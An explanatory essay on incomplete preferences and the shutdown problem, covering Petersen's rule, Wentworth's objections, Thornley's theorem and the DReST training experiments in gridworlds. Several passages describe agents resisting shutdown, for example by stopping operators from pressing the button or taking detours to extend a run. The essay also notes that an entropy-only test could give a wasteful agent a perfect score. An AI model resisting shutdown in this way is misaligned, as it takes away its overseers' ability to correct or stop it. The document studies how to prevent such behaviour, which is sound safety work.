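Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know that they can swap it for anchovy, and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni, but can't get pepperoni directly. Their vetoes leave them stuck with mushroom. Under Petersen's rule, they will swap it, because they could end up with pepperoni, which they prefer to mushroom, and they may finish with either anchovy or pepperoni. This does not commit them to ranking anchovy above mushroom, since both would be acceptable if they had to choose between just those two.

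Petersen's rule also blocks a standard way of exploiting incomplete preferences. An agent that cannot compare hay with water might swap two bales of hay for a bucket of water, and then the bucket for one bale. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but the agent ends up with less hay than it started with. An agent that follows the rule will not finish with one bale, because it could have kept two.

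Petersen proves that the rule prevents such losses under several different assumptions about how agents plan. The preferences may have gaps but must not contain a cycle in which the agent strictly prefers each option to the next. An agent that chooses its favourite plan anew at each step is then safe as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backwards from its predicted later choices is safe without that condition, which matters in versions of Newcomb's problem. An agent that commits to a plan at the start and always follows it is safe by construction.

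These guarantees compare only the available plans. If the pair starts with anchovy three times in four, no plan without a random draw is better for both people than keeping what they have. The rule therefore allows them to keep it, although the randomised contract would be better for both. If they have a suitable coin and count its use among their plans, the rule no longer allows them to keep what they have. It still allows several other plans, such as always finishing with anchovy, which is worth 3 to David and 1 to John. The pair can thus avoid the loss without first settling on one utility function.

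A second worry is that an agent might lose its gaps gradually, as each choice restricts the next. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it does not happen if the agent knows which choices it may face. If the agent later discovers unexpected choices, none of its gaps close as long as those choices lead only to outcomes it already knew about. Choices that bring new outcomes may close some gaps, but there is a limit. For example, suppose the agent can compare two outcomes only if they involve the same shutdown time, in which case it prefers the one with more money. It will always be free to choose between the best outcome for one shutdown time and the best outcome for another.

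### A plan drawn at time zero

In Petersen's example, a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. It picks one arbitrarily and starts walking. An observer can soon predict where it will end up, but this does not show that the mule preferred that option. Both were acceptable before it chose, and Petersen argues that observing a choice cannot show which options had been acceptable.

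Wentworth objected in the comments on the post that this distinction is of little use to someone who wants to shut down a machine. As he understood the rule, the agent selects one acceptable plan at time zero and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. It might select a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. In his view, the proposal makes the agent fill all the gaps in its preferences immediately, rather than preventing it from filling them.

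Petersen gave two replies. First, a single choice does not reveal a complete preference. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and cannot compare either with B. Offered all three, it may pick B once and A+ the next time. Second, the gaps in the agent's preferences are meant to make it unwilling to shift probability between different shutdown times. If several plans are acceptable ex ante, the agent doesn't mind which it follows, so it has no reason to manipulate the button. Petersen agreed that this is not enough to make an agent shutdownable. Thornley's proposal includes further conditions on how the agent chooses under uncertainty, and Petersen had not yet worked out formally how they combine with the new rule.

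The first reply assumes that the agent draws again when the offer is repeated. An agent that draws its plan once and keeps the result, as with the Sunday coin, would pick B every time, just as an agent that prefers B would. Petersen's rule permits both drawing again and keeping the first result, because it specifies which plans are acceptable but not when the agent must choose between them or whether it may choose again.

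Wentworth's objection therefore applies to an agent that treats the drawn plan as a goal. If someone moves the hay, a mule whose goal is the hay will follow it, while a mule that reconsiders at each step may go to the water instead. But a plan can also cover interference. An agent could commit at time zero to walking to the hay but stopping if anyone blocks the way, and it would then be predictable and still harmless. Whether it selects that plan or one to push past the obstacle depends on the additional conditions.

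Another participant in the discussion worried that the agent might use its starting situation to break ties between acceptable plans. If nobody has pressed the button at the start, the agent would then steer towards the best outcome in which the button stays unpressed, including by preventing anyone from pressing it. Petersen's rule would still count the best outcome with a press as acceptable, but the agent would never select it.

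### Training agents to vary how long they run

The proposal that prompted this dispute responds to a theorem by Thornley. As Thorstad (2026) describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under conditions that mostly look innocuous, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press. An agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself.

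Thornley and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by removing preferences about when shutdown happens. They want agents to have preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. Suppose such an agent prefers a long run with two coins to a long run with one, but lacks a preference between either of these and a short run with one coin. It must then have a preferential gap, for the same reason the tea drinker does.

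To train for this, they group runs into series. The agent cannot tell which run in the series it is in. Its reward for collecting a coin in run $i$ is

$$\lambda^{\,N - (i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m},$$

where $c$ is the coin's value, $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $N$ is how often it has already chosen the current length in this series. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. They call this a DReST reward function, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories".

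Two measures summarise what the agent has learned. NEUTRALITY is the entropy of the run length $L$,

$$-\sum_l P_\pi(L=l)\,\log_2 P_\pi(L=l),$$

which is 1 bit when the agent chooses each of two lengths half the time. USEFULNESS is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

$$\sum_l P_\pi(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C \mid L=l]}{\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[C \mid L=l]},$$

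where $C$ is the value of the coins. Both $C$ and $m$ discount coins that the agent collects later. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the expected reward over a series of two or more runs also has the maximum possible score on both measures.

The experiments used gridworlds, which are small mazes of square cells. In the main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Ten agents trained with the DReST reward function and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 2,048 series of 64 runs, with $\lambda = 0.9$. The ordinary agents learned to press the button nearly every time and collect the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and collected the best available coin in either case. They learned to collect coins about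 as quickly as the ordinary agents did.

In another gridworld, Thornley and colleagues removed the division by $m$ and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. NEUTRALITY remained above 0.5 bits for every value between 0.1 and 10. With two lengths, 0.5 bits means choosing the rarer one about 11% of the time, so the agent may still have chosen one length much more often than the other. In the journal version, published later in 2025, they describe their findings as "some initial evidence" that the method could work for advanced agents.

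The experiments do not yet show incomplete preferences in any single agent. Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each gridworld. One set of agents chose at random between a long run with two coins and a short run with one, and another set chose at random between a long run with one coin and a short run with one. The pattern that reveals incomplete preferences appears only when we combine the two sets' choices, and different agents could produce it even if each had a utility function. Thornley and colleagues plan to train one agent on many gridworlds, and expect it to show the whole pattern.

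They also report that the "shutdownability tax" is small in this setting, meaning that DReST agents need little extra training. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high safety tax, but that tax is reduced performance rather than extra training. In the main example, an agent that chooses each length half the time collects coins worth 2.5 on average, while one that always chooses the long run collects 3. Both can have perfect USEFULNESS, because that measure is designed to exclude what an agent loses by choosing a short run.

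### One draw for a series, or one for each run

The reward function favours drawing a new length for each run over drawing one length for the whole series. Suppose the agent always collects everything available in a series of two runs with two possible lengths. With $\lambda = 0.9$, its reward in the first run is 1. In the second run, its reward is $0.9^{1/2} \approx 0.949$ if it repeats the first length and $0.9^{-1/2} \approx 1.054$ if it chooses the other.

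| Policy | Expected reward for the series | Entropy of run length |
|---|---|---|
| Always long | 1.949 | 0 bits |
| One fair toss for both runs | 1.949 | 1 bit |
| A fair toss for each run | 2.001 | 1 bit |
| Long, then short | 2.054 | 1 bit |

The entropies are the same for the last three policies because they use the probability of each length averaged over both runs. The rewards differ, and the difference grows with the number of runs. Over 64 runs, one toss for the whole series would earn about 18.8, and a toss for each run would earn about 66.9.

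The last row earns the most, but the agent can't follow it without knowing which run it is in. Randomising is optimal here because the agent is absent-minded. Over 64 runs, an agent with a counter could choose the long run 32 times and then the short run 32 times, and earn about 102. The method therefore works only if training gives the agent no clue about its place in the series, which may be harder to ensure for an agent with a memory than for these simple ones.

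### Would such an agent allow an interruption?

Within a single run, the reward does not depend on whether the agent makes its random choice early or late. Suppose that an agent passes three buttons in turn, each of which extends the run, giving four possible lengths. It could draw one of the lengths at the start, with probability 1/4 each. Or it could draw afresh at each button, continuing with probability 3/4 at the first, 2/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third. Both methods give each length a probability of 1/4, so both score the maximum NEUTRALITY of 2 bits. If the agent also collects the same coins under both methods, it earns the same reward.

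Two agents that choose at random at different times may react differently to interference, even if they could have identical scores without it. Suppose someone blocks the way to the only button in a gridworld after the run has begun, and the agent could reach it by a detour that costs a coin. An agent that drew "long" at the start and treats this as its goal will take the detour. An agent that draws only on reaching the button will never make the draw if it has no other reason to go there. This comparison is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result.

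A late draw can still be unsafe. If an agent tosses a fair coin whenever it has a chance to delay shutdown, and gets ten chances, it will delay shutdown at least once with probability 99.9%. An early draw can be safe if the seed determines only which way the agent turns at a junction, since the agent will then walk up to the obstacle and stop there. NEUTRALITY measures how often each run length occurs in undisturbed runs, but safety depends on what the policy does when someone disturbs a run.

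In addition to NEUTRALITY, Thornley and colleagues use a separate condition, being neutral (in lower case), which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between run lengths. They also address the worry that an agent trained to choose lengths at random would resist shutdown at random. They argue that, in the real world, a competent agent never assigns any run length a probability of exactly zero, so resisting and allowing shutdown are both lotteries over the same lengths, with different odds.

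For example, suppose that resisting shutdown makes a long run 99% likely and allowing it makes a short run 99% likely. The agent collects 3 coins in a long run and 2 in a short one, but resisting costs 0.1 coins in either case. An agent that maximises expected coins expects 2.89 coins from resisting and 2.01 from allowing shutdown, so it resists. A neutral agent compares runs of the same length. Resisting gives it 2.9 coins instead of 3 in a long run, and 1.9 instead of 2 in a short one, so it allows shutdown every time.

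The argument requires that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every run length and better for at least one. Thornley and colleagues think this is likely because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could use to pursue its goals.

Thornley and colleagues also have to explain why an agent that chooses lengths at random would be neutral. They compare it to a customer who gets a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by the spin of a wheel. If she lacks a preference between the flavours, she will not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. If she freely spins the wheel on Monday but bribes the server to bias it on Tuesday, she is paying for a change in the odds that she could have had for nothing by choosing differently on Monday. They prove a general version of this, and expect training to eliminate such wasteful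 policies.

The proof treats a policy as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, so it does not represent a seed separately. We can include an early draw by making its result part of the state. But an agent that has drawn "long" and is committed to it would always choose the long run in that state. By the behavioural definition, it then prefers the long run, so a principle about agents that lack a preference no longer applies. This is Wentworth's objection applied to a single run.

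The whole policy may still be wasteful ex ante, because the agent could raise its initial odds of drawing "long" instead of taking a detour later. Training could therefore discourage the detour, but only if it includes obstacles of this kind. The gridworlds in the experiments are deterministic. Thornley and colleagues plan to test whether their agents are neutral in gridworlds with an element of chance, such as buttons that only sometimes delay shutdown. Such a test could detect commitment to an early draw only if the obstacle appeared after the agent had started its run.

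### Thompson sampling

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, gives a natural reason to doubt that random choice shows a lack of preference. The learner draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. This makes its choices random, but its only goal may be reward, which a utility function can represent.

Suppose the learner faces two slot machines, A and B, and thinks each pays $1 with an unknown probability, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. At first it chooses each machine half the time, so by the behavioural definition it lacks a preference between them. If someone adds a guaranteed cent to every play of A, the learner will choose A about 51% of the time. It would always choose A with the cent over A without it. Thornley and colleagues use this pattern to identify a preferential gap, yet the learner is only uncertain about which machine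 pays more.

They use "preference" as shorthand for behaviour, because an agent's behaviour is what matters for shutdown, so they could reply that the learner does lack a preference between the machines for now, whatever it ultimately wants. This defends the definition, but it also means we can't use it to predict how the learner will behave once it has more information. If A really does pay more often, the learner will come to choose it nearly every time.

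The learner may also pay to change the odds. Suppose a wheel selects the machine, with equal probability, and for 10 cents the learner can raise the probability of its chosen machine to 0.9. If it has drawn the hypothesis that A pays 80% of the time and B 30%, the change seems to it to be worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 dollars, so it pays. After another draw, it might pay the same amount to favour B. Given its actual beliefs, the machines are equally good, so it is wasting money in the way that Thornley and colleagues expect training to eliminate. But it chooses at random when the choice is free, so a test that measured only the entropy of its free choices would give it a perfect score.
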